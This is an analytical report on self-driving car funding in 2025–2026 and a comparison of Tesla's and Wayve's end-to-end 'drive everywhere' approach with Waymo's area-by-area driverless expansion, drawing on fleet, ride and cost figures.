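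Most of the money in Waymo's $16 billion round seems to have come from its parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) names the investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital as leaders of the round and mentions "Alphabet's strong sustained support as our majority investor", but doesn't give the amount each investor contributed. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet would put in $13 billion. Waymo has not confirmed that number, though the research firm Sacra also says that Alphabet supplied the "significant majority".

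If Bloomberg's figure is right, outside investors contributed about $3 billion, more than all companies together raised in 2023 by F-Prime's count. But a parent company funding its subsidiary is different from investors returning to an industry. Without Alphabet's $13 billion, Crunchbase's total for early 2026 would be $8.4 billion, below its $12.7 billion for 2021, so the record it reported in April depended on Alphabet. This comparison somewhat understates 2026, because it sets three and a half months against a full year and the 2021 figure also includes some Alphabet money.

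The number of deals had not risen either. S&P Global counted 54 by 28 April, or 31% of the 172 recorded in all of 2025, with 32% of the year gone. But the largest deals involved much more money than before. Elizabeth Todd, a private equity lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Vidal and Gupta that the sector is a "winner takes most" environment. She said private equity firms want growth and a way to sell their stake within five to ten years, which few self-driving companies can offer.

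### Wayve, Waabi and Uber

Other companies raised more in early 2026. Crunchbase's $5.4 billion without Waymo nearly matches its total for all of 2025. Part of that went to Shield AI, but S&P Global's data also show an increase. Without Waymo and Saronic, its total is $5.5 billion in four months, or about $17 billion at an annual rate, compared with $10.18 billion in 2025. Annual rates based on a few big rounds are unreliable forecasts, but this is a clearer improvement than anything in 2024.

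S&P Global puts US investment at $18.27 billion, of which Waymo and Saronic raised $17.75 billion. All other US companies in its count, including suppliers, shared about half a billion dollars. Companies in other countries raised $5 billion.

The foreign companies include Wayve, from Britain, and Waabi, from Canada, which both use end-to-end learning. Wayve had raised more than $1.3 billion from investors including SoftBank, Microsoft and Nvidia before its 2026 round. That round made it one of the year's three largest recipients in Crunchbase's data. It was presumably no bigger than Saronic's $1.75 billion deal, the largest after Waymo's in S&P Global's count.

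*Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors led by Khosla Ventures and G2 Venture Partners committed $750 million of the $1 billion Waabi announced in January. Uber will provide the other $250 million as Waabi meets milestones in deploying robotaxis. Before the announcement, Waabi had worked on trucks, and the Volvo trucks using its software in Texas still had safety drivers. Waabi plans to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on Uber's platform, but would not say when or where.

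Uber, which sold its own self-driving unit in 2020, has made several such commitments. It invested $300 million in Nuro, which makes self-driving software, and the carmaker Lucid, which together aim to supply 20,000 robotaxis. It also promised up to $1.25 billion through 2031 to the carmaker Rivian, with plans for up to 50,000 more. With the Waabi deal, these commitments total up to $1.8 billion and about 95,000 cars. Only the $300 million is described as already invested. The rest is conditional or a maximum, so these figures belong as much with the forecasts in the previous section as with the funding totals.

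### The loan, and the second half of 2026

In October 2026, Waymo borrowed money for the first time. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports that the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the $5 billion loan. According to Octus, a credit news service, Waymo first sought $2 billion to $3 billion, and a source said that even that amount would be among the largest financings on record for a company with negative operating earnings.

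The interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, a margin that will cost Waymo about $260 million a year if it borrows the full amount. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Waymo is borrowing to expand its fleet and cover rising AI costs. Some of the money will go toward increasing the fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

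Lenders mainly need Waymo to keep making its payments and, unlike shareholders, gain nothing extra if it takes over the taxi business. They may also expect Alphabet to cover the payments if Waymo can't. Still, the $5 billion is outside money, and it is more than the roughly $3 billion that outside shareholders seem to have invested that February. Venture totals normally exclude loans, so the 2026 funding figures probably won't include it.

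Figures for the rest of the year mostly cover robotics as a whole. In an update described in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026), F-Prime counts $50.7 billion for all robotics by the end of September and projects $60.7 billion for the year. It attributes much of the growth to autonomous vehicles and defense, but does not give separate amounts for them. Faisal calls the totals global, though those for 2022 to 2024 match F-Prime's series for the Americas, Europe and Israel.

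Crunchbase recorded $9.9 billion in funding for robotics startups in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* (2026). AlleyWatch's *The 15 Largest US Funding Rounds of August 2026* (2026) also includes autonomous trucking. Neither source gives a total for self-driving vehicles after April. Later deals can only add to the year's record total, but it isn't clear whether companies other than Waymo kept raising money at their spring pace.

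The update also raised F-Prime's robotics total for 2025 from $20.4 billion to $22.1 billion, possibly because some deals reach the databases late. If so, the very low 2025 figure for self-driving companies could also rise a little.

### What the funding data leave out

F-Prime puts the investment needed to bring autonomous vehicles to commercial scale at $50 billion over more than ten years. The true cost must be higher, because funding databases record only the money companies raise in deals, not what a large company spends on its own project.

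Sacra's funding total for Waymo seems to leave out most of what its parent company spent before 2020. Sacra says that Waymo has raised about $27 billion "since its inception", but its four rounds from 2020 to 2026 already come to at least $26.35 billion. That leaves almost nothing for the 11 years before the first round, when Google and then Alphabet paid for everything. Some costs still appear only in Alphabet's accounts, such as a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation that Alphabet recorded because Waymo's valuation had gone up.

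These counts almost entirely omit Tesla, one of Waymo's main competitors, because it is a listed carmaker that pays for its self-driving engineers and computers out of general company funds. They also omit the money that car buyers paid in advance for "Full Self-Driving". General Motors is a mixed case because its subsidiary Cruise raised money from outside investors but also received direct support from GM. F-Prime leaves Cruise out of its figures for 2024, the year GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

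Chinese spending is even harder to see in these figures. The technology company Baidu runs its robotaxi business internally. Two specialist firms, WeRide and Pony AI, went public in the US in late 2024, so the money they have raised from stock markets since then is not venture funding. F-Prime's self-driving series also excludes Asia, which received about $10 billion of the $28 billion invested in robotics worldwide in 2021.

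The 77% fall in 2022 and 2023 was in the money companies raised. A company that raised a large sum in 2021 could keep spending it for years, so spending on development probably fell later and by less than fundraising did.

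## The case that one trained system will drive everywhere

People drive with two eyes and a brain, and someone who learned in Leeds can drive on unfamiliar roads in Lisbon. Tesla and the British company Wayve conclude that driving is one general skill, and that a large enough neural network, trained on enough examples, should be able to drive on any road without separate engineering for each city.

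Musk usually argues that people designed roads for eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the right equipment for driving on them. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), Jeffrey Hawke and colleagues at Wayve wrote that the industry was still building on decisions from a decade earlier, and proposed systems that learn to drive from data instead.

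The appeal is partly financial. A company that maps and tunes its software for every city has to pay for that work each time it expands, while a company whose network works everywhere can add each additional city at almost no extra cost. Tesla would gain even more, because it could turn cars it has already sold into robotaxis with a software update.

The comparison with people shows that light carries enough information to drive by, but not that a network small enough to run on a car's computer can use that information as well as a brain does.

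### From a customer's car to a software update

Tesla's cars film the road while their owners drive. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said in October 2025 that the fleet could supply 500 years' worth of driving footage every day. Nearly all of it is uneventful, so Tesla first has to choose what to keep.

Small programs in the car, called triggers, save a short clip when they detect something that may be useful, such as hard braking or a driver doing something the software would not have done. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in 2021 that his team had written 221 triggers for one project and gathered a million ten-second videos over seven rounds of collecting clips and retraining. Engineers can also request more clips of a particular problem from the fleet. When snow thrown up by a truck hid it from the software, Tesla collected 10,000 similar clips in about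 a week.

The clips also have to show good driving. People often roll through stop signs, and a network that copies average drivers will do the same. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes workers in Buffalo, New York, grading clips by whether the driver behaved like a five-star Uber driver.

The network then learns to imitate the drivers in the clips. In the simplest version, the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal values θ to minimize Σ‖f_θ(x_t) − a_t‖², where x_t is what the cameras recorded at time t, a_t is what the driver did, and f_θ(x_t) is what the network would have done.

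A well-known weakness of imitation is that the clips contain few examples of recovering from the edge of the lane, because good drivers stay near the middle. A network that drifts slightly is then in a less familiar position, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, showed that if a network errs with probability ε at each step along the demonstrator's route, its expected total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT². A journey ten times as long could then have a hundred times the expected error.

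Simulation helps because it exposes the driving network to the results of its own actions. Tesla and Wayve both train a second network, a world model, to generate video of what would happen if the car steered or braked in a certain way. Wayve trained an early one, GAIA-1, on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Engineers can replay a near miss with the pedestrian stepping out half a second earlier, rewarding the driving network for making progress and penalizing it for collisions. But a world model also learns from recorded driving, so it is least reliable for events that have rarely been filmed.

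Finally, engineers fit the network onto the car's computer, test it on past failures, and release it to employees, then some customers, then the rest. Whenever a driver takes over, the car can save that moment as a new clip.

Until 2023, Tesla's networks mainly recognized what was around the car, while programmers wrote much of the code that decided what to do on city streets. Isaacson reports that the network that replaced this code performed poorly until it had trained on at least a million video clips, and became very good after a million and a half. Musk demonstrated it in a live video in August 2023, and had to intervene when the car misread a traffic light. Tesla released it widely in early 2024 as version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), saying that one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

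Elluswamy's best argument for the change is that a network can learn to weigh trade-offs from what people do. Suppose a large puddle covers the car's lane, and avoiding it means briefly using the oncoming one. Without such a network, a programmer would have to write down how bad the puddle is and how clear the other lane must be, and then do the same for countless other trade-offs.

### Wayve's tests in unfamiliar cities

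Tesla's supervised software already steers on almost any road in the United States. This is good evidence that one system can handle a wide range of roads, but weaker evidence that it can do so reliably, because the driver is there to correct it. Wayve has tested more directly how a trained network drives in places that are new to it.

| Test | Training data | Where the car drove | Result Wayve reported |
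|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 30 hours of human driving | 35 km of new urban routes | Followed the routes in simple traffic |
| 2021 | London | Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester | Drove without training on those cities |
| 2024–25 | Britain, plus 500 hours from the US over eight weeks | United States | Matched its performance in Britain |
| 2025 | Britain and the US | Germany | Started out three times better than it had in the US |
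| 2025 | Several countries | More than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan | Drove without training on each city first |

The American and German tests are the most informative. American traffic keeps to the other side of the road and follows different signs, so the network needed local data, but eight weeks of it is little compared with building a new system. The better start in Germany suggests that what the network learned in a second country helped it in a third, as expected if driving is mostly one skill. However, these results are relative, so matching the performance in Britain means little to a passenger who doesn't know how often the car needed help there.

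The tests in 500 cities are weaker evidence than they sound, because a short visit rarely reveals a rare problem. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would be far too unsafe to use as a robotaxi. Yet if it drove 20 miles in each of 500 cities, it would make about one such mistake in total, and nearly every city would look like a complete success. The tests show that the system can handle ordinary driving in new places, but because safety drivers were in the cars throughout, they leave open whether it could be trusted there alone.

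### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla also holds that cameras are the only sensors a car needs to see the road. Its robotaxis have eight cameras, while Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. A company can rely on end-to-end learning without accepting Tesla's view of sensors. A prototype that Nissan built with Wayve's end-to-end software in 2025 had 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar.

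Tesla's simplest argument against lidar was once its cost. An early roof-mounted lidar cost about $75,000, more than most cars. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. Since then the Chinese manufacturer Hesai has announced a model for less than $200. Waymo's cars are still expensive. The International Energy Agency puts newer ones at around $70,000, down from over $100,000. But they carry a lot of computing equipment as well as several lidars, and Waymo buys the vehicles from other manufacturers, so lidar explains only part of their cost. A better version of the cost argument is that cameras were cheap enough to put in every Tesla years ago, which is why Tesla has millions of cars collecting video data.

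Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025. Karpathy had shown examples from Tesla's own cars in 2021. The radar repeatedly lost track of a car that was braking hard, and it could mistake a bridge for a stopped vehicle and slow the Tesla down for no reason. The cameras alone did better in both cases. Tesla had begun leaving radar out of its North American Model 3 and Model Y in May of that year.

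The standard reply is that software can combine the two sensors' measurements, weighting each by its precision, in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the typical error. If the camera measures the distance to a car as 66 meters, give or take 5, and lidar measures it as 60 meters, give or take 0.1, the lidar reading gets 2,500 times the weight, and the combined estimate is within a centimeter of 60 meters. This method works less well when one sensor detects an object and the other detects an empty road, because the car must then either brake for something that may not exist or risk hitting it. So Musk has identified a real problem, but Karpathy's examples involved an old, coarse radar, and lidar can measure the shape of a bridge well enough to tell it from a truck. Musk also said in the same post that conflicting sensors were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Waymo opened freeway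 rides to the public three months later.

Supporters of lidar care most about redundancy. If cameras and lidar each independently miss one pedestrian in a thousand, both will miss only one in a million. The real gain is smaller because some conditions, such as thick fog, affect both. Tesla's cameras overlap, which protects against one breaking, but low sun can dazzle two neighboring cameras at once.

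US regulators opened an investigation of 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Musk says Tesla deals with glare by giving its network the raw light readings from the camera, before the processing that makes a picture look good to people and discards detail. This should help in many cases, though not when the sun has saturated the sensor or mud covers the lens. A camera-only car can also slow down when it cannot see, as a sensible driver would. At night, headlights light the road ahead for the cameras, while lidar supplies its own light and works equally well to the side, where the headlights don't reach.

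Tesla's driverless cars have shown that lidar isn't strictly necessary. But lidar is now so cheap that the case for leaving it out of new cars looks weak, unless Musk is right about conflicting readings. Tesla has a particular reason to say he is, since it has sold millions of cars without lidar as future robotaxis.

### Eight service areas in two states

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025. Every car carried a safety monitor, an employee who could stop it. Tesla began running some cars without monitors in January 2026, but the change was gradual. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

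| Area | First rides without a monitor | Size (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January 2026 | 690 |
| Dallas | April 2026 | 150 |
| Houston | April 2026 | 254 |
| Miami | July 2026 | 59 |
| Orlando | July 2026 | 26 |
| Tampa Bay | July 2026 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | November 2026 | 144 |
| San Antonio | November 2026 | 274 |

Together the eight areas cover about 1,600 square miles, according to the latest available figures. Every car in Tesla's largest area, 1,096 square miles around San Francisco, still has a safety driver.

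When the Cybercab joined the Austin fleet in early September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported Tesla's total as one million unsupervised miles, with 420 vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs. By Tesla's earnings call on 21 October, the total had passed 3.3 million miles. If both figures were current when Tesla gave them, the fleet was covering almost 50,000 miles a day, which is plausible given that it had grown to 811 registered vehicles in Texas alone. By 4 December Texas listed 1,958, including 1,224 Cybercabs, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

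These numbers support part of Tesla's case. A camera-only car running a trained network can carry paying passengers without a safety monitor on board, and Tesla expanded from Austin to seven more areas in less than seven months. That pace makes it hard to argue that each city needs years of preparation. Skeptics who said Tesla could never remove the monitor without adding lidar were wrong.

The record is much weaker evidence that the system can drive everywhere. Snow is rare in all eight areas. The distance is too short to settle how safe the cars are, at under 2% of the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo has reported. Cybercabs, too, drive themselves only inside the areas Tesla has mapped out for the service. When they get stuck there, staff drive them remotely, according to a summary of Musk's December remarks in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. In October US regulators were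 reported to be looking into allegations that the robotaxis ignored lower speed limits near schools. If the allegations are right, they point to a practical difficulty with the one-network approach, because those limits depend on local signs, flashing lights and the time of day.

A service that stays inside its boundaries cannot show that the software no longer needs them, even if Tesla drew them out of caution. Opening a large area with regular snow, or letting the cars leave their areas altogether, would be a better test.

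### Customers' cars and the HW3 computer

On the October call, Tesla said that unsupervised driving would reach owners of private cars in the middle of 2027, but that they too could use it only within the robotaxi areas. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, took the date to mean the second quarter. Six weeks after the call, Musk made the much less specific forecast that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027.

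Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, said on the same call that the company was trying to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Dow objected that buyers would have a car with no steering wheel months before they had software to drive it. By December, Musk was saying that these sales were going slowly because the car has no steering wheel or pedals.

Many existing owners will not get even the limited version. In 2016 Tesla said that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware," and it later charged up to $15,000 for the software (Electrek, 2026). The computers in those first cars proved too weak, so Tesla replaced them for buyers of the software with a third-generation model, HW3, which it had started installing in new cars in 2019. About four million cars have HW3.

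Tesla was slow to say that HW3 was not enough either. Musk was "not 100% sure" about it in October 2024. In January 2025 he conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers (Electrek, *Elon Musk finally admits that Tesla will have to replace its HW3*). That October the chief financial officer said the company had "not completely given up" on HW3. In April 2026 Musk said HW3 "simply does not have the capability," and Quartz (2026) reported that the four million cars would need new cameras as well as new computers. Tesla then did not address the subject on its October call, although a question about upgrades was among the five most popular with shareholders (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

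Musk gave a new explanation at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. He said HW3 has something like a hardware bug in a part of the chip that Tesla licensed from another company. Tesla had designed HW3 to have about a third of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, but it has only an eighth. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives HW3's actual bandwidth as about 28 gigabytes per second, compared with the 68 Tesla announced in 2019 and the 224 of AI4. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the fault.

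Low bandwidth restricts Tesla to a smaller network because the chip has to read the network's internal values from memory each time it processes a new set of camera images. Tesla's cameras have recorded 36 frames per second, so a chip that reads 28 gigabytes per second can read roughly 0.8 gigabytes per frame, enough for about 800 million values of one byte each. The announced speed would have allowed 1.9 billion, and AI4's allows 6.2 billion. These are rough upper limits, since a chip also uses its memory for other things and need not run every part of the network on every frame.

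HW3 might not have been good enough even without the fault. AI4 has more than three times the bandwidth Tesla intended for HW3, and owners of AI4 cars still have to supervise. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla announced no replacement computers at the meeting. The estimated 300,000 people who bought FSD for an HW3 car will be able to transfer it to a new Tesla and get a discount, though Musk did not say how large. More than 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a Dutch-organized group that is preparing legal action.

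AI4 could also prove too small. Tesla has developed a version with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. In April, Electrek (2026) took this as a sign that Tesla's engineers were already running short of memory on the original. Cybercabs use a modified AI4 that private buyers cannot get in other models. Musk says the latest software, version 15, has ten times as many parameters as its predecessor.

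Whenever Tesla told buyers that a car had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, it was in effect predicting how large a network the task would take, before anyone had built one that worked. So far it has been wrong about two generations of computers. For the claim that one network can drive everywhere, needing better computers is mostly a matter of cost, since a robotaxi company can install them in its own fleet. It is a much bigger problem for Tesla's plan to turn millions of cars already on the road into robotaxis by software update.

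## The case for driverless service in chosen areas, widened step by step

Waymo removes the driver first, in one small area where it believes it can show that the car is safe on its own, and then adds streets, speeds, weather and cities. Amazon's Zoox, the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, and the American truck developer Aurora take roughly the same approach.

Supporters argue that a company can test a car on a known set of streets but not on every street in the world. Driverless service in one district also earns fares and lets engineers see what happens when nobody is there to correct the car. A company that waits until its system can drive everywhere gets neither the fares nor that information in the meantime.

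### How Waymo opened Denver

Waymo followed its usual sequence in Denver. Its cars began testing and collecting three-dimensional data on the city's streets in September 2025 (The Colorado Sun, 2026). At this stage of a launch, the fleet is small and closed to the public, and specialists drive the cars at first (Waymo, 2023). The company planned to start the same way in Germany, with mapping and specialist drivers (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

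Next, the software drives while a specialist sits in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares the car's performance in the new city with "a proven baseline" and refines the software where local conditions require it.

This comparison means Waymo needs much less test driving in each new city. Serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet could not drive enough miles in each one to prove statistically that it was safe there. Waymo in effect relies on the evidence from its older cities and looks for signs that the new one is different. However, a local hazard may not turn up during the months of testing.

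Before removing the specialist, Waymo checks the system against twelve acceptance criteria. It applies the same analysis to new areas, new vehicle models and software updates that affect safety, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already made readiness a condition for entering new environments when the company's only public driverless service was in the Phoenix suburbs.

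Waymo began driverless rides in Denver with its own employees in July 2026, then opened them to the public on 1 September, starting with people who had signed up in advance. The first service area covered about 50 square miles and left out the airport and the mountains. Waymo chose this boundary itself, since Colorado law would have let it drive anywhere in the state.

Waymo's staff call this gradual widening "land and expand". Its Phoenix service area has grown to 350 square miles. Lambert reported that Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week in October 2026. Waymo adds freeways and airports separately. When it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it was about to start driverless testing on the city's freeways, which it called the final step before taking passengers on them.

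### From three and a half years to eleven months

The best evidence for this approach is that Waymo now opens service in new cities much faster than it used to. The table shows how many months it took in each city before driverless rides were open to anyone in the service area.

| City | Start | Open to anyone | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | April 2017, first public passengers, with staff aboard | October 2020 | 42 |
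| San Francisco | August 2021, first public passengers, with staff aboard | June 2024 | 34 |
| Dallas | July 2025, announcement | August 2026 | 13 |
| Tampa | November 2025, announcement | October 2026 | 11 |

In Denver, Waymo took about 12 months to go from collecting its first street data to carrying its first public riders. The table probably understates the improvement, because Waymo had already tested in Phoenix and San Francisco before carrying its first passengers there. Waymo did not make the task easier by starting with smaller areas, since its first driverless area, in the Phoenix suburbs, was also about 50 square miles.

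Waymo (2022) predicted that it would be able to open each new territory faster, though it would still face local problems such as snow in New York City and human-like mannequins in Los Angeles. That prediction was correct, and it deserves some weight because many other forecasts in this industry have failed.

Besides better software, state permitting may be another reason. Waymo removed the driver in San Francisco in March 2022, first for its own employees (Waymo, 2022). California approves robotaxi services in stages, and Waymo received the last of its four approvals from the state's utilities commission in August 2023. The wait for that approval accounts for 17 of San Francisco's 34 months, although the company was presumably improving the software in the meantime. Colorado and Florida have no comparable series of permits.

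Waymo has far more money and staff than it did in 2017, so it can prepare several cities at once. In February 2026 it admitted its first public riders in four cities on the same day. Shorter gaps between city launches therefore don't prove that each city takes less work. Waymo says local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which would be better evidence, but it doesn't say how many it finds.

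Expansion still looks slow in some places. Waymo is preparing to put its first cars on Toronto's streets and aims to carry riders there in 2028, CleanTechnica reports. Canadian rules may explain some of the slow pace, but Toronto also has much harder winters than Dallas or Tampa.

### Fifteen US areas, most of them small

By the end of October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its fleet had about 4,000 cars. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown for 1 September, before the Las Vegas launch and the October expansion.

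| Area | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Dozens in each | 50 to 60 each |

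In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six areas. By late August it served about twice as many areas, but weekly rides had risen only to "more than 500,000", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. More than two thirds of Waymo's cars were in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, which helps explain why new cities have added so few rides.

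California publishes the most detailed data. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier. But July and August had averaged only about 288,000 a week, and the third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's. The dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving.

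Growth in California has slowed, even leaving aside the summer. Weekly paid trips there rose from about 122,000 at the end of 2024 to 315,000 in June 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, which is 5% or 6% a month. September's record was only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April, a rise of less than 2% a month. Road to Autonomy expects more than 2 million monthly trips by early 2027, which would require a return to about 5% a month. The area Waymo reports on to the state has more than tripled, to 18 counties, but Hubbard treats this as a statement of intent, because the filing doesn't show where the rides happened.

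Herger's estimate that the whole fleet gives about 4 million rides a month looks too high. He attributes 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area alone, but Hubbard's figures average 1.36 million a month for all of California in the third quarter. California's roughly 2,100 cars gave about 170 rides each per week in September. If the other cars had been equally busy, the national total would have been about 650,000 a week, or 2.8 million a month, but most of them were in newer markets and may well have been less busy.

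Waymo aims to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but on these numbers it will almost certainly miss that target. Its reported fleet plan looks just as ambitious. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, says Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. It would have to add about 4,000 in ten weeks, after adding roughly 500 in the previous two months.

*Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a Training Data podcast interview with the company's co-chief executive, reports that half of Waymo's 20 million rides had taken place in the previous seven months and presents this as exponential growth. But a cumulative total can keep rising quickly after weekly ridership stops growing. A service that stayed at 500,000 rides a week would add another 15 million in seven months.

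### Chinese fleets, Zoox and Aurora's trucks

Companies other than Waymo have also made this approach work. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about half of Waymo's figure in August 2026. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had about 750, and began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi the same month. These fleets have presumably grown since.

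The Chinese services are useful evidence because they run different software in different traffic. If only Waymo had succeeded, its money or its engineers might explain why. But Chinese cities decide where companies may test and charge for rides, so a service area there reflects official policy as well as the company's confidence in its cars.

Zoox opened a driverless service in Las Vegas in September 2025, using a vehicle with no steering wheel. Waymo followed a year later, and Hyundai-backed Motional became the third there in December 2026, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). One city can evidently attract several driverless fleets while most cities have none. Companies are choosing places with many paying passengers and good weather, which makes business sense, but they learn less about difficult roads there.

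Driverless trucking expands one route at a time. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it said the observer did not drive. Aurora added night driving that summer and a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, in the autumn. It had passed 100,000 driverless miles by October.

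A freeway route has few pedestrians and no left turns across traffic, and a truck can run it thousands of times. But a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, so its sensors have to see farther. Aurora needs far fewer miles of road than Waymo to have a useful business, because freight is concentrated on a few corridors.

### The "false summit"

In August 2026, Waymo argued that the driver-assistance route leads to a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain only from below. A car seems nearly perfect to an owner who supervises it for 12,000 miles a year and has to prevent one crash in that time. Yet American drivers go a few hundred thousand miles between crashes serious enough to be reported to the police, so the system would have to be dozens of times better to match them without supervision. The owner would barely notice that improvement, since it would remove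 a single incident a year.

Waymo also argues that a supervising driver hides problems from the engineers. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, an attentive driver may brake before the software responds, and nobody finds out what the car would have done.

The company's distrust of driver assistance also comes from a test Google ran around 2013. Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, told them to keep watching the road, and filmed them. Some looked at their phones or put on makeup, and one fell asleep. Google then gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

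Tesla's side replies that when a customer takes over, the software may have been about to fail, and that Tesla's customers provide far more such cases than any test fleet could. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo also relies heavily on simulation, and says it runs tens of billions of simulated miles a week, so it can hardly dismiss the method, though it can fairly say that simulation is not enough.

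Driver assistance also brings in money. Tesla had 1.48 million subscriptions to supervised Full Self-Driving in the second quarter of 2026, up 56% from a year earlier, according to Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber*. The newsletter argues that profits from supervised systems could speed up the development of driverless ones. It also notes that WeRide has made commitments in supervised driving, so a company can pursue both.

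According to Electrek, Tesla's supporters argue that the company is close to a system that generalizes and would then quickly overtake Waymo. Electrek saw no clear evidence of this in August, when the latest total it had for Tesla was 380,000 unsupervised miles. By late October Tesla had reported more than 3.3 million, but Waymo covers about that distance in nine days in California alone.

Tesla's robotaxis have shown that a driver-assistance product can become a driverless one, contrary to the simplest version of the "false summit" claim. Waymo claims that only a purpose-built system can do this *safely*, and Tesla has driven too little to settle that. Tesla removed its drivers much as Waymo recommends. It chose an area, put employees in the cars, took them out gradually and then added areas. The case for removing the driver step by step therefore looks stronger than the case against starting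 from driver assistance.

Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators and the rest of the industry to adopt favor a company that has already done years of testing.

### Can enough areas add up to everywhere?

The main objection to Waymo's approach is that it will never produce a car that can drive anywhere. If engineers have to prepare every area, Waymo could keep adding areas without the car getting any better at handling roads nobody has prepared.

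Waymo's list of service areas is still short. The areas in Bloomberg's breakdown add up to about 1,600 square miles, and October's expansion brought the total to around 1,850, not counting Las Vegas. About 80% of Americans live in urban areas, which cover roughly 3% of the country's land, or about 100,000 square miles. Waymo therefore covers under 2% of urban land and a negligible share of the rest. Covering every urban area would take about 2,000 launches of 50 square miles each.

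Whether that is realistic depends on how fast the cost falls. In many industries, each doubling of experience cuts costs by a fairly steady percentage. If that pattern holds here and the first area costs c₁, the nth costs c₁ × n^(−b), where a larger b means faster learning. Waymo doesn't publish its cost per area, so the table's figure of $100 million for the first area is an assumption.

| Saving with each doubling of areas | Cost of the 2,000th area | Total for 2,000 areas |
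|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $200 billion |
| 20% (b ≈ 0.32) | $8.7 million | $25 billion |
| 50% (b = 1) | $50,000 | $0.8 billion |

With no learning, the plan could work only in the richest cities. With a 20% saving, the total is about what Waymo has raised from investors so far. Even then, the company would stop early, because it opens an area only if it expects to earn back the cost. It starts where many people take taxis, so the expected income per area falls as it adds more areas. In a town with enough demand for only two robotaxis, it would never earn back $8.7 million, though it might earn back $50,000.

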